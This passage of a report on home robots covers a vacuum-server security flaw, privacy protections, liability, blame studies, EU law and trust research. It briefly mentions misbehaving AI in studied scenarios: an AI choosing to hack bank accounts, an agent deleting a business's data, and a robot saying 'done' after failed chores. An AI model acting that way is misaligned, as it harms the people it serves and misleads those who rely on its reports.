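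DJI said it had found the problem itself in late January and was already fixing it. According to DroneXL (2026), which draws on The Verge's reporting, a DJI spokesperson then told The Verge that the company had fixed the flaw. Shortly afterwards, Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still reporting to his app, including one that a Verge journalist was reviewing. DJI had not applied its first patch to all its servers. It released further patches in February, but Azdoufal said he had found at least two more weaknesses that they did not address. One let people view their own vacuum's camera without entering its security code.

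The DJI spokesperson may have believed the fix was complete, but that makes little difference to a household that could not check or repair the servers. Unplugging the vacuum was the only protection that did not depend on DJI.

A humanoid with remote operators needs the same kind of connection, since the operator must be able to see through the robot and move it. An intruder could use a hijacked vacuum to look around at floor level, but could use a humanoid to open the front door. Børnich has acknowledged there is always a risk of a security breach, according to The Jerusalem Post, although 1X says it has built in several layers of protection. The vacuum incident shows that a company can sincerely say a problem is fixed and be wrong, though it does not show that NEO has the same flaw.

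### Technical protections and what they cost

Processing data inside the robot offers the broadest protection, because video that never leaves the home cannot leak from a company's servers. NEO has a powerful onboard computer, and Компьютерра reports that the robot makes its basic decisions there without a constant connection to a data centre. But a robot that sends no data out of the home cannot have a remote operator, and it can use only the AI models that fit on its computer. The manufacturer also would not see the failures it needs to learn from. The recordings would still be in the robot, where a thief or a suspicious partner might find them.

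If a robot has no motor to open the shutter over its camera lens, neither a software fault nor a hacker can open it. But NEO needs its cameras to walk, so an owner could close a shutter only while the robot was parked. Shutters are therefore better suited to evenings and visits from guests than to the hours when the robot is working. A switch that disconnects the microphones would be equally dependable, but the robot would then not hear anyone shout "stop".

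The system can also filter a robot's video before a remote operator sees it, for example by blurring people or replacing the image with a simple model of the room. Filtering on the robot itself protects the household better, because the company never receives the clear video. If the company's server does the filtering, an intruder on the server might still see everything.

Filters also make mistakes. Suppose a camera records 30 images a second and the software fails to spot a person in 1% of them. In a ten-minute session it would send 18,000 images, 180 of them showing the person clearly. One would be enough to identify someone getting dressed. A stricter filter could blur anything that might be a person, but it would sometimes blur the laundry too. An operator who cannot see faces may also miss that a child is frightened or that somebody is about to step into the robot's path. A filter for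 people would not hide the name on a prescription or a bank statement left on the table.

A data-flow display does not reduce what the robot can do. It might show that video from the kitchen is going live to an operator in California, with people blurred, and that the company will delete it afterwards. This applies Dourish and Button's idea for file copying to a robot's video. The display would include much of what the Duke participants wanted to know, such as what the robot collects, why, and who receives it.

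The display's main burden on people is the attention it takes, and it can show only what the manufacturer knows about its own systems. A display on a Romo might have shown video going to DJI's servers, as usual, without showing that the servers were passing it on to Azdoufal.

The robot could guard against that by checking permission itself. The owner's phone would give it a temporary key for Tuesday's session, and the robot would refuse anyone without the key, even if the request came through the manufacturer's servers. With this check, a server that mixed up its customers could not have handed over control of 7,000 machines. But if the robot got stuck against a radiator while the family was on holiday, the company could not move it until somebody in the household sent a new key. Most families would probably accept that for a machine with hands, as long as the robot could still stop safely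 on its own.

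## Who answers for mistakes and harm

Suppose a home robot leaves the kitchen tap running and the sink overflows. By the time anyone notices, the water has ruined the floor and stained the ceiling of the flat below. The family will want to know what happened, who is responsible, and who will pay.

Families currently have little power to find out why a home robot failed. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, imagine a neighbour finding a grandmother collapsed on the floor while her care robot, which should have called for help, wanders around the flat. Her relatives would be "totally reliant on the goodwill of the robot manufacturer" to learn why, and the manufacturer might not have the tools to find out. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, concludes that people need to know that a specific party will answer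 for an AI system's mistakes and that there is a clear process for handling them.

### Blame for a machine that decides

Kianzad, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Accountability-Aware Design of Voice User Interfaces for Home Appliances*, showed 15 people videos of someone talking to a smart washing machine. In every video the machine failed to get the clothes clean, whether the job was ordinary mud or wine on a valuable sweater. The machine worked in one of four ways:

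- Automation: it chose the wash cycle itself.
- Recommendation: it offered options and the user picked one.
- Instruction: it also explained the reasons for each option.
- Command: the user set the cycle by voice, without advice.

Participants ranked the four versions by how accountable the machine was for the failure. "Accountable" meant taking ownership of the outcome, which is closer to the everyday sense than to computational accountability. On average, they held the automatic version most accountable and the command version least. Only the differences between the command version and the others were statistically reliable, and for the sweater, the difference between command and instruction fell just short of significance. People apparently blame a machine more once it has some say in the decision, but the study does not show that blame rises with each further step of automation.

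The paper's abstract also reports that people were more satisfied with automated systems, but the difference was not statistically significant for either job. In interviews with eight of the participants, some liked automation for routine washing because they didn't have to think, but preferred detailed instructions for expensive clothes.

One interviewee said that if the machine had explained the consequences beforehand, "it should be your fault instead of the machine". A manufacturer could exploit this by adding warnings that shift the blame without making the machine better at removing wine. The rankings compared versions of the machine, so they do not show how people would divide blame among the machine, its user and its maker.

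### Owner, maker, operator and robot

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in the UK and US to rate blame from 0 to 100 after an AI system hacked bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, average blame was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user had only asked for money and the AI chose to hack, it was 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. In another version, where the developer had skipped safety tests, people judged the user to be less of a cause, but their view of the AI barely changed.

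The researchers also reversed the roles, so that an AI asked a person for money and the person chose to hack. That person received an average blame rating of 94, 20 points more than the AI had for the same choice. People may judge a remote operator more harshly than a robot's software for the same mistake, though a study of a deliberate crime is weak evidence about accidents such as leaving a tap running.

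*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used accidents instead, including one in which an AI agent deleted a business's data. The researchers asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, and 36% assigned some fault to the AI itself in at least one. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system.

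Three jurors had initially assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One of them moved the AI's whole share to the company, raising it to 55%. Another ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user, so the company's share fell. Of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, 73% moved some blame to the victim or user that could have gone to the company. The figure is 27% if everyone's share is allowed to grow in proportion. In a home, the user and the victim are often the same person, so the family could take on more of the blame in both roles.

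A humanlike robot might attract more of this blame. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) found that people blame an AI more when they see a humanlike mind in it, and warned that companies could use AI as a scapegoat. Nguyen's jurors showed at most a weak link of this kind.

The closest evidence on robots under different kinds of control comes from surgery. In *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, respondents most often blamed the surgeon (49%) when the surgeon made the decisions, and the manufacturer (63%) when a robot malfunctioned while carrying out the surgeon's plan. They reached no consensus when the robot made most of the decisions: 40% chose the surgeon, 25% the manufacturer and 21% the hospital.

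There is less evidence on whether teaching a system makes its owner more to blame for its mistakes. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment in four countries in which training a language model on the user's own work did not significantly change how much people blamed the user for harmful text, with a partial exception in China. Owners may blame themselves more than others do. In *Human strategies for correcting `human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025), some people apologised to "Laundrobot" and doubted their own instructions when it put clothes in the wrong basket, as the study had planned. An owner who reacts this way may never report a software fault.

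### The flooded kitchen under three kinds of control

The water damage looks the same whoever or whatever was controlling the robot, so the cause has to come from records.

| Who was in control | Records that would settle the cause | Who probably holds them |
|---|---|---|
| The robot, acting alone | Camera images, commands to the hand, the hand's actual movements, the robot's decisions | The robot and its manufacturer |
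| The robot, following the owner's teaching | The demonstration, what the software learned from it, later practice runs, software updates | Mostly the manufacturer |
| A remote operator | The operator's controller movements, the video the operator saw, connection faults, the time of each handover | The company that employs the operator |

If the robot was acting alone, comparing the commands with the movements would show whether it tried to close the tap and lost its grip or never tried. The images might also show that it closed the tap but a worn washer let the water through, in which case the tap needs repair.

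Now suppose the owner had taught the robot to soak pans by demonstration, leaving the tap running slowly and turning it off later, out of the robot's sight. The recording would show that the lesson was incomplete, but not whether a well-designed robot should have noticed that the sink was about to overflow, whatever its owner had shown it. If the robot had soaked pans safely for months and flooded the kitchen the day after an update, the update would be the obvious thing to suspect.

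When a remote operator shares control of a robot with its software, the handover between them matters most. The operator might end the session expecting the robot to turn off the tap, when the software has already marked the chore as finished. A recording of the kitchen would show only a robot walking away from a running tap. To find the cause, an investigator would need to know who had control at each second and what information the software received at the handover.

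In all three cases, the family depends on companies for most of the evidence, and those companies may have to pay if that evidence counts against them.

### Event recorders for robots

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard. The recorder stamps each entry with the date and time. It can store camera images, sound, text commands, each motor's commanded and actual positions, and the robot's decisions with the reasons for them. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

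The draft would not guarantee that a family could find out what happened in the kitchen. Nearly all the operational data is optional, including decisions and camera images, so a robot could comply while recording almost nothing useful. The draft has no dedicated field for live remote control, though a manufacturer could add one. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. An aircraft recorder keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's may keep only 30 seconds. With similar limits, a robot could overwrite its record of the flood before the family returned from a weekend away. Saving the record automatically when the robot detects water or a fall would help, but the robot could fail to detect either.

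Records also need interpretation. Winfield and Winkle's team worked through an imaginary investigation of the grandmother's accident. The robot's data showed that it had repeatedly lost its connection to the home's sensors and had asked for help aloud, which she probably did not understand. Its own sensors were also producing errors, and only the cleaner's testimony explained that she had caused them by wiping the robot with disinfectant. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, tried combining recorder data with interviews to investigate an accident acted out by volunteers.

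These investigations aim to prevent the next accident. In aviation, investigators keep their work separate from decisions about blame so that witnesses will speak openly. A family with a ruined floor wants compensation as well as prevention, but a manufacturer may be less frank with a safety investigator if the family's lawyer could obtain the findings. Winfield and colleagues also left open who would investigate an accident in a private home.

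IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. For users, level 1 is essentially a manual. At level 3, users can ask why the system has just done something, and at level 4, what it would do in an imagined situation. For investigators, the higher levels call for detailed logs. Separate grades are useful because a robot that explains itself well to its users could still keep no records useful for investigating a flood.

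### The EU's law on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if nobody was careless. It explicitly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still applies to earlier products. A product is placed on the market when a company first supplies it in the EU, so a robot that a shop received in November 2026 falls under the old rules even if a family buys it in January 2027.

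A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this easier:

- Disclosure: once someone has sued and presented a plausible case, the court can make the company hand over relevant evidence it holds. The court can also require a form that is easy to understand, and must take account of trade secrets.
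- Presumed defect: the court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- Complex cases: if proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or the causal link is likely.

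The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. The defence could matter for robots built on new kinds of AI model.

If the robot flooded the kitchen while acting alone, the family could argue that leaving a tap running is an obvious malfunction. The manufacturer might reply that the tap was faulty, and would have good reason to produce its logs. But the duty to disclose evidence covers only what the company already has and doesn't require it to keep logs. If it kept none, the family would have to rely on the rule for complex cases.

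If the owner's teaching contributed to the damage, compensation depends on who is claiming. Suppose the family's repairs cost €4,000 and the neighbour's €2,000, and a court finds that the software was defective but the owner was 25% at fault. The court may cut the family's compensation to €3,000. The neighbour can still claim the full €2,000 from the manufacturer, because someone else's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the manufacturer owes her.

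An operator's mistake fits the directive least well, since the robot may have worked perfectly. The directive covers digital services that a product needs for one of its functions, so a faulty video link might count as a defect, but an operator forgetting to turn off a tap probably would not. The family would probably have to claim under its contract or national negligence law, without the directive's help with evidence. It could therefore have more trouble proving its case, even though people may find a careless operator the easiest to blame.

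Manufacturers cannot use their terms of sale to exclude liability under the directive. They also cannot avoid it by showing that the defect appeared after the sale, if it came from their own update or from their failure to supply a necessary safety update. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is liable too, so families can sue someone in the EU.

### Access to data and reports of security incidents

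The EU's Data Act lets users get some records without suing. Since 12 September 2025, users of connected products have been able to request, free of charge, the data that a product generates and the company can readily obtain. They can also have the company send the data to someone else, such as a repairer or insurer. For the kitchen, the data could include motor positions and connection logs.

The right belongs to the product's user, so the neighbour downstairs cannot invoke it. It covers raw and lightly processed data but generally not what a company's software infers from them. The family might get data on the hand's movements but not the software's inference that the tap was closed. Like the rules on disclosure, the right does not require a company to keep as much data as a flight recorder would.

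Under the Cyber Resilience Act, which deals with security, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours, and they must also inform affected users. Manufacturers would have to report an intruder who took over robots and opened taps, but not a robot's own misjudgement of a tap, even if the same error flooded a hundred kitchens. Most of the Act's other duties start in December 2027.

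### The United States

No American state has enacted a strict liability rule specifically for AI products, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Families can still bring ordinary product liability and negligence claims, but the results vary by state. If a court puts a family's loss at $4,000 and finds the owner 10% at fault, the family receives $3,600 under pure comparative negligence. Under contributory negligence, which a few states keep, any fault leaves the family with nothing. Many states bar claims only when the victim's share of the fault reaches about half.

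The shifts in blame in the jury experiment can therefore have large financial consequences. A juror may see moving a few points of blame from the robot to its owner as a small correction, but in some states it would eliminate the claim. When the researchers explained such thresholds and showed jurors the money at stake, few changed their findings enough to cross one.

### What remains a matter of contract or goodwill

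European law comes closest to meeting the expectation of compensation, at least when the product is defective. But the directive does not cover damage to the defective robot itself. If the water destroyed the robot, the family would need a guarantee or a claim against the seller. The directive also excludes property used only for work, so it would cover a soaked family laptop but not one kept solely for business.

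Finding out what happened depends more on the company's choices. A household can demand existing data, but it has no general right to an event recorder, an independent investigation or, without going to court, an explanation it can understand. Few people would sue for an explanation over a €300 repair. The company could fill much of this gap by promising in its contract to preserve records after an accident, identify who had control and report the findings within a fixed time. It could also promise to pay for a remote operator's mistakes without requiring proof of negligence.

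No law requires a company to apologise for a robot's mistake or send someone to clean up after it. Stedtler and Leventi (2025) argue in *Who is responsible?* that people may expect already disadvantaged groups to put a robot's errors right. They do not test this, but someone at home has to clean up before any compensation arrives, and it may well be whoever did the housework before the robot came.

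Many families would turn first to their home insurer. If the policy covers the flood, the insurer can pay for the floor and may then take over the family's claim against the manufacturer, as the directive allows. The insurer has the money and expertise to demand the logs. But it may decide that a modest claim is not worth pursuing, in which case the floor would be replaced but the robot might leave the tap running again.

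## How these expectations affect trust and acceptance

A family whose robot has flooded the kitchen might keep using it for laundry but never again leave it alone with a running tap. They still accept the robot, since they are willing to own and use it, but they no longer trust it in the kitchen. People can also trust a robot to fold their towels properly and still not want one in the house.

Trust is justified when it matches how reliable the system is at the task. Suppose a robot breaks 5 of every 100 glasses it puts away. An owner who lets it handle everyday tumblers but puts away the crystal by hand has judged it about right. Letting it handle the crystal would be overtrust, and watching it put away every tumbler would be undertrust. A household benefits from trusting the robot more only if that trust is justified, though the manufacturer can profit either way.

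### Usefulness, ease of use and the rest of the household

The best-known theory of why people adopt a technology is the technology acceptance model, which the researcher Fred Davis developed in the 1980s to explain why office workers did or didn't use new software. According to the model, people intend to use a product if they believe it is useful and easy to use, and their intentions largely determine whether they use it. Ease of use also makes a product seem more useful, because people get the same result for less effort. Researchers usually ask people to rate how much they agree with statements about each belief, then estimate how well the ratings predict their intentions.

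The model suits one person choosing a tool for their own work. But in a home, one person may buy the robot vacuum, another may pick up the toys so that it can run, and a third may be trying to sleep while it runs. Donald's automatic windows would also score highly on the model, because they cool the house and take no effort, but the workshop participants objected that they could let in burglars, traffic noise and bees.

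Later versions of the model added factors such as other people's opinions, but there are also problems with how researchers measure acceptance. *Technology Acceptance in Socially Assistive Robots*, a review of research on robots that help people through social interaction, criticises the reliance on questionnaires and recommends also observing and recording how people use robots at home. The studies it covers also did not account for how long people had spent with the robot. First impressions are often positive, but the review warns that they may change drastically, especially among older people at home.

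Domestication theory starts from the household instead. *The robot that stayed*, a study of families who kept a social robot after its retirement, describes the theory's stages. A household acquires a technology, finds a physical place for it and works it into its routines, and the technology then becomes part of how the household presents itself to others. Finding a place for a humanoid could be hard in a small flat. The theory draws attention to problems that ratings of usefulness would miss, but it does not predict how many people will buy or keep a robot.

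### What people say in surveys

YouGov (2025) polled 1,247 US adults online on 30 and 31 January 2025, shortly after companies showed prototype household robots at the CES trade show. It found that 38% were interested in having a robot to help with household tasks. Interest was twice as high among people aged 18 to 34 (52%) as among those 55 and over (26%).

Cost was the most common concern (60%), followed by reliability and performance (49%), privacy and data security (48%), the safety of family members (43%), lack of space (33%) and job losses (21%). About half the respondents would pay no more than $1,000, and another 24% would pay between $1,001 and $5,000. The $20,000 price of 1X's NEO would therefore rule it out for most of them, regardless of its explanations or timing.

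The poll's published list of concerns does not include whether people could understand the robot, choose when it works or limit what it decides, so the poll can't show how these expectations rank against cost. Reliability and privacy were practically tied, given the margin of error of three percentage points.

People's willingness to share data depends heavily on who receives it. In a Japanese survey about home-care robots that Chiba University reported in 2025, about 80% of users were willing to share information such as vital signs and voice data with health professionals for research, but only 40–50% were comfortable sharing it with robotics companies.

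The university reports 4,890 participants, but the results come from 1,122 actual or potential users and 83 developers. If the others did not respond, those who did may have been unusually interested in robots, and people who followed news about robots were more willing to use one. Women were slightly more positive than men, whereas in YouGov's American poll 43% of men were interested, compared with 33% of women, so neither pattern is likely to hold everywhere.

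The best figures on ownership come from *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted between 17 and 23 February 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In the survey, 35% of respondents said they had a smart speaker, 18% a doorbell that uses AI, 13% a vacuum that uses AI and 11% a thermostat that does. Before asking whether respondents had a vacuum that uses AI, the researchers explained that such vacuums do things like work out a room's layout. Some owners may still not have known what their device does, and 4% of all respondents were unsure about their thermostat.

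### Humanoids compared with simpler robots

People who would welcome help from a robot do not necessarily want a humanoid. Radka, Layne and Cakmak (2025), in *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, showed people in the US and UK AI-generated pictures of robots helping older adults with eight tasks. For each task, one picture showed a humanoid and another showed a special-purpose robot, such as a stairlift or a disc-shaped vacuum. In the first of two studies, 40 people chose which they would prefer to have in their home:

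| Task | Humanoid | Special-purpose robot | Either | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 17 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Dressing | 22 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Managing medicines | 13 | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| Getting around | 9 | 27 | 3 | 1 |
| Climbing stairs | 10 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| Cooking | 17 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Vacuuming | 8 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Laundry | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Overall | 15 | 18 | 7 | 0 |

People clearly preferred the special-purpose robots for medicines, getting around, stairs and vacuuming, where such devices are already on sale. For dressing, cooking and laundry, the alternative to the humanoid was an experimental robot arm, which held a sharp utensil in the cooking picture. Some of the preference may therefore reflect the products' familiarity rather than their shape.

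In the second study, 36 other people rated each robot on a five-point scale. Most were neutral about whether a robot would reduce their sense of agency, but for a humanoid that feeds people, the median answer was "somewhat agree". People's sense of agency varied much more in the survey that compared user-programmed and remotely operated robots, probably because that survey's descriptions specified who was in charge and the second study's pictures did not.

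Participants were generally not worried about privacy with special-purpose robots and were neutral about it with humanoids. For help with dressing, medicines or stairs, they were significantly more concerned about a humanoid than about a special-purpose robot. One participant said the humanoid's dark, blank face reminded them of a security camera. A feeding arm may also have a camera, so people may be judging privacy partly by whether a machine looks as if it is watching them.

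Radka and colleagues told participants to assume that the robots had passed extensive tests and had approval from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. This removed much of the worry about reliability, and several participants cited the assumption to justify high ratings. The pictures also couldn't convey what it is like to share a room with a large moving machine. At a conference in 2025, the researchers asked six people with disabilities whether they would want a humanoid's help with everyday tasks, and all six said no.

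### Worrying about privacy and buying the device anyway

In Pew's survey, 71% of adults thought that increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% thought it would make it more secure. Yet 35% had a smart speaker. Since 71% and 35% add up to 106%, at least 6% of adults must have had a speaker while expecting their information to become less secure, and the real overlap is probably much larger.

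These people may still mean what they say. The question was about AI in general, so someone could fear data leaks from banks and hospitals but see little extra risk in a kitchen speaker. Others may dislike the speaker but live with the person who bought it. A buyer also gets the convenience of a speaker every day, while the harm from lost privacy is uncertain and may come years later, from a company the buyer has never heard of.

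Privacy concerns also keep some people from using AI at all. Gottfried and colleagues found that 54% of adults who don't use chatbots said a major reason was concern about how their personal information would be used, though more (60%) said they weren't interested. Surveys of a product's owners miss anyone whose concerns stopped them from buying it.

A purchase shows that someone preferred having the device, on the terms available, to going without it. The owner might still have chosen a version that kept recordings in the home if the shop had sold one at a similar price.

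### When explanations raise trust

A robot can seem more dependable without working any better. In *Bridging the Awareness Gap*, Zhao, Duggi and Yuan (2026) had 30 people ask for objects such as water or fruit, which a wheeled robot fetched from another room. In one condition, the wheeled robot worked out of sight without reporting its progress. In the other, a humanoid robot called Pepper stayed with the person, announced each stage and showed progress on a tablet. If the wheeled robot failed, Pepper said so and asked whether to try again.

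Participants rated the system with updates as clearer, more dependable and more enjoyable, and 83% preferred it. The software for moving, grasping and recovering from failures was the same in both conditions, and the total time did not differ significantly. The dependability rating covered people's sense of control as well as perceived reliability, so it may have been higher partly because Pepper asked before trying again. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the explanations and this extra control.

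Updates also took up people's attention. With updates, participants spent 84.6% of the robot's working time looking towards something related to the task, compared with 15.8% without them. Zhao and colleagues count this as a benefit, but someone who sent a robot for a snack so they could keep reading might not.

Extra trust in a robot is justified if its reports help people tell good work from bad. If a robot completes 80 out of 100 chores but says "done" after every one, anyone who believes it will be wrong 20 times. If it instead asks for a check after 25 chores, including 18 of the 20 failures, and says "done" after the other 75, then 73 of those reports are correct, or about 97%. The robot is no better at chores, but people know when to rely on it. A warmer voice might also raise trust, but it wouldn't justify that trust because it wouldn't help people tell which chores were done.

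An explanation can also change what people believe about a problem without clearly changing what they do. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video of a home health robot telling its user to take medicine at 4 pm, although the user remembered 5 pm. When the user questioned the robot, one version just repeated the time, while another gave details from its records, mentioning an iPad and the family's shared account. Participants then decided what they would do in the user's place.

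Of the 166 people who chose one of the two times, 68% followed the robot. The share was 73% among those who got the short answer and 63% among those who got the detailed one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trust ratings did not differ significantly either. But half the people who got the short answer thought the user had made a mistake, such as forgetting the time, compared with 22% of those who got the detailed one. The most common guess in the detailed group was that someone else had changed the schedule.

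People's decisions were closely linked to these guesses. Of those who blamed the user, 87% followed the robot, compared with 46% of those who blamed the robot and 34% of those who suspected that someone else had changed its information. A larger study might therefore show that a detailed explanation does make people more cautious. But the researchers asked for reasons after the decision, so some people may have chosen a time first and then found a reason to match.

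The researchers describe the results as a tendency towards overtrust. That is debatable, since nobody in the video established which time was correct, and a written schedule is often more reliable than memory. The 12 people who suspected that someone had altered the schedule and followed it anyway are better evidence of overtrust. In a real home, they could have read the label on the bottle or asked the rest of the family. An explanation that prompts people to do that is useful even if it doesn't change their trust in the robot.

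### Following a faulty robot

How much people say they trust a robot can be a poor guide to whether they will do what it asks. The best-known demonstration is a University of Hertfordshire experiment reported in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015). Forty people met a home companion robot that either worked properly or made obvious mistakes. The robot then made unusual requests, including one to pour orange juice over a plant, which 27 of them did.

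Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults made little difference to whether they complied with its requests. Compliance depended more on the kind of request, including whether its effects could be undone.

Salem and colleagues showed that people's ratings of a robot can differ from how they behave towards it, but not that people would ruin their own plants at a robot's request. Guests in a research project may assume that the researchers have approved the robot's requests. The results are also more than ten years old. A robot built on a current language model could answer someone who asked what the juice was for, and a plausible answer might make people more likely to comply or might expose the mistake.

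Later work has not settled the matter. In *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, a small replication attempted during the COVID-19 pandemic, Kannan, Yu and fellow students at Carnegie Mellon University compared a robot that was always right, one that was always wrong and one that made two mistakes before getting the last item right. Participants rated the third robot highest, perhaps because it seemed to be improving, but the differences in trust were not statistically significant. Judging from the averages, each group had about three people, far too few to confirm or refute the original result. According to the students, *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017) also found no significant difference between correct and faulty robots.

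People can also be too willing to let a robot in. Robohub's *In automation we trust* describes a 2016 experiment in which a student, Serena Booth, had a robot wait outside a university residence and ask people to let it in. People on their own did so in 19% of trials and groups in 71%. Only one of the 108 participants asked whether the robot had card access. Booth thought that people might feel safer in numbers. Each person in a group may also have assumed that somebody else would object if something was wrong, which could happen just as easily in a family.

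A robot may even win trust by being attentive. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), people searched for symbols outdoors with a robot and then solved puzzles after seeing the answers it recommended. They received no feedback on their own performance or the robot's. The paper reports that people trusted an attentive robot even when it was wrong. Households consider attentiveness part of suitable behaviour, so an attentive robot could lead people to overestimate its competence at something unrelated.

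### Why people stop using home robots

Hour-long experiments cannot show whether people will still use a robot months later. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk (2017), in *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, placed 70 robots in people's homes for six months and asked why some people refused or abandoned them. They concluded that people accept a robot at first only if it is enjoyable and easy to use, and keep it only if it does something useful. This supports the technology acceptance model's choice of factors but suggests that their importance changes over time.

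*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016) draws on data collected at six points during a trial. Ratings of the robot fell at first and later rose. The paper attributes the rise to people's tendency to like things more as they become familiar. The average could also have risen without anyone changing their mind if the least satisfied people had stopped answering. Either way, a company that surveyed its customers only after the first few weeks would get a misleading picture.

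For *Faulty Coffees*, Wilson, Hastie and colleagues (2026) ran a robot barista for five weeks in a housing complex for people over 50 in Stockton, England. Residents could get a free coffee every day by talking to it. The researchers wanted to see whether building a story into the conversations would keep people interested, but few residents returned often. Many came once out of curiosity. The robot also broke down, some residents found it hard to use, and relationships within the complex affected who took part.

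Basic faults have interrupted trials in family homes too. In *Designing Robots for Families*, four of the eight families lost time with their robot because it failed to dock and recharge. For technical reasons, one family's robot never left its dock. The robots gave anywhere from two reminders in one family to 25 in another. One parent "honestly loved it", but several families said four days were too few to judge whether the robot would change their routines.

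Households seem to accept a robot more readily when it fits their routines. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), seven of ten families said they had worked a robot for school-related activities naturally into their day during a one-week trial. One father liked having it help his child while he made breakfast or got people out of the door. *Robots in Family Routines* (2024) argues that designers could sustain interest by building robots into family routines and rituals, and cites research in which habitual use and a place in the daily routine reinforced each other. The one-week trial was too short to test whether routines sustain interest, because the novelty may not have worn off.

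Of the four expectations, coordination has the most support from these trials. They provide much less evidence about explanation and control, partly because none of these robots spent money or handled anything dangerous. People might not care why a robot made coffee but still want to know why one reorganised their medicine cabinet.

### How makers shape expectations

People's expectations of a product come partly from its maker. Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 designers, developers, researchers and product managers who worked on smart-home products at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The interviews took place between February and April 2025, mostly at company offices in India and the UK. Their paper, *From Rights to Rites*, describes the work as balancing "rights", the company's legal, safety and policy requirements, with "rites", a household's own norms of care, privacy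 and respect.

People learn from a product's default settings what behavior is normal for it. If a speaker offers suggestions from the first day, its owner learns to expect interruptions. One interviewee preferred to introduce autonomy gradually, "like a conversation, not a switch", so that people could refuse each step. Another described an assistant that had become pushy over several releases, although nothing had broken and no single update had seemed important.

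Tone also matters. Company policy required one team to announce when a device was recording, and the team softened the announcement so that it would not interrupt conversation. "We follow GDPR but soften the tone; ethics should still feel polite", an interviewee said, referring to the EU's data-protection law. The teams usually compromised by having the system give a small, constant signal that it was active and a fuller explanation on request.

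When a product upset people, the interviewees treated fixing the fault as different from admitting that the company had overstepped and changing the behaviour. Some took long silences or declining use as signs of discomfort, which is risky because someone who has stopped talking to a speaker may be offended, bored or away from home.

These employees were describing their own work, and the researchers had recruited them through professional contacts. Their accounts show how people at large companies think about expectations, but not whether households found the softened announcements polite or even noticed them.

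### Managing expectations or meeting them

Vishwarupe and colleagues make a good case that companies cannot avoid influencing what people expect. Any default, voice or advertisement shapes expectations, even if the maker gives it no thought. They also point out that people may reject a system that works correctly if it is intrusive or rude, so improving its reliability is not enough.

But managing expectations can also replace improving the product. According to expectation-confirmation theory, which Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss, people's satisfaction depends on how their experience compares with what they expected. If a robot completes 56 out of 100 chores, a buyer who expected 90 will be disappointed and one who expected 40 will be pleased, but both will have 44 chores left to do.

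Lowering expectations is reasonable when it gives people accurate information they can plan around. A family that knows its robot needs five minutes to fold four towels can start it earlier. But a warning in the manual that windows may open while the house is empty would not make a resulting burglary acceptable, even if the burglary was less surprising. A warning also would not excuse a robot that spends money on a child's orders, or one that nobody else in the house can stop. In such cases, makers have to meet households' expectations or leave the feature out.

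Softened disclosure falls between these cases. A company could test it by playing the gentle recording announcement in homes with visitors, then asking the visitors whether they knew the device was recording. If they knew, the announcement was polite and still informed them, but otherwise the company made the product more acceptable by keeping people unaware of something they might have objected to.

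Companies benefit when buyers expect a lot before a sale and little afterwards. 1X's pre-order terms, which call the product information on its website a general illustration, protect the company if the robot falls short of its advertising. Published success rates for ordinary chores would be more useful to buyers, provided they appeared next to the price. If a robot failed at four chores in ten, buyers could then take that into account before paying, rather than learn it from an apology after delivery, when they could only decide whether to return the robot.
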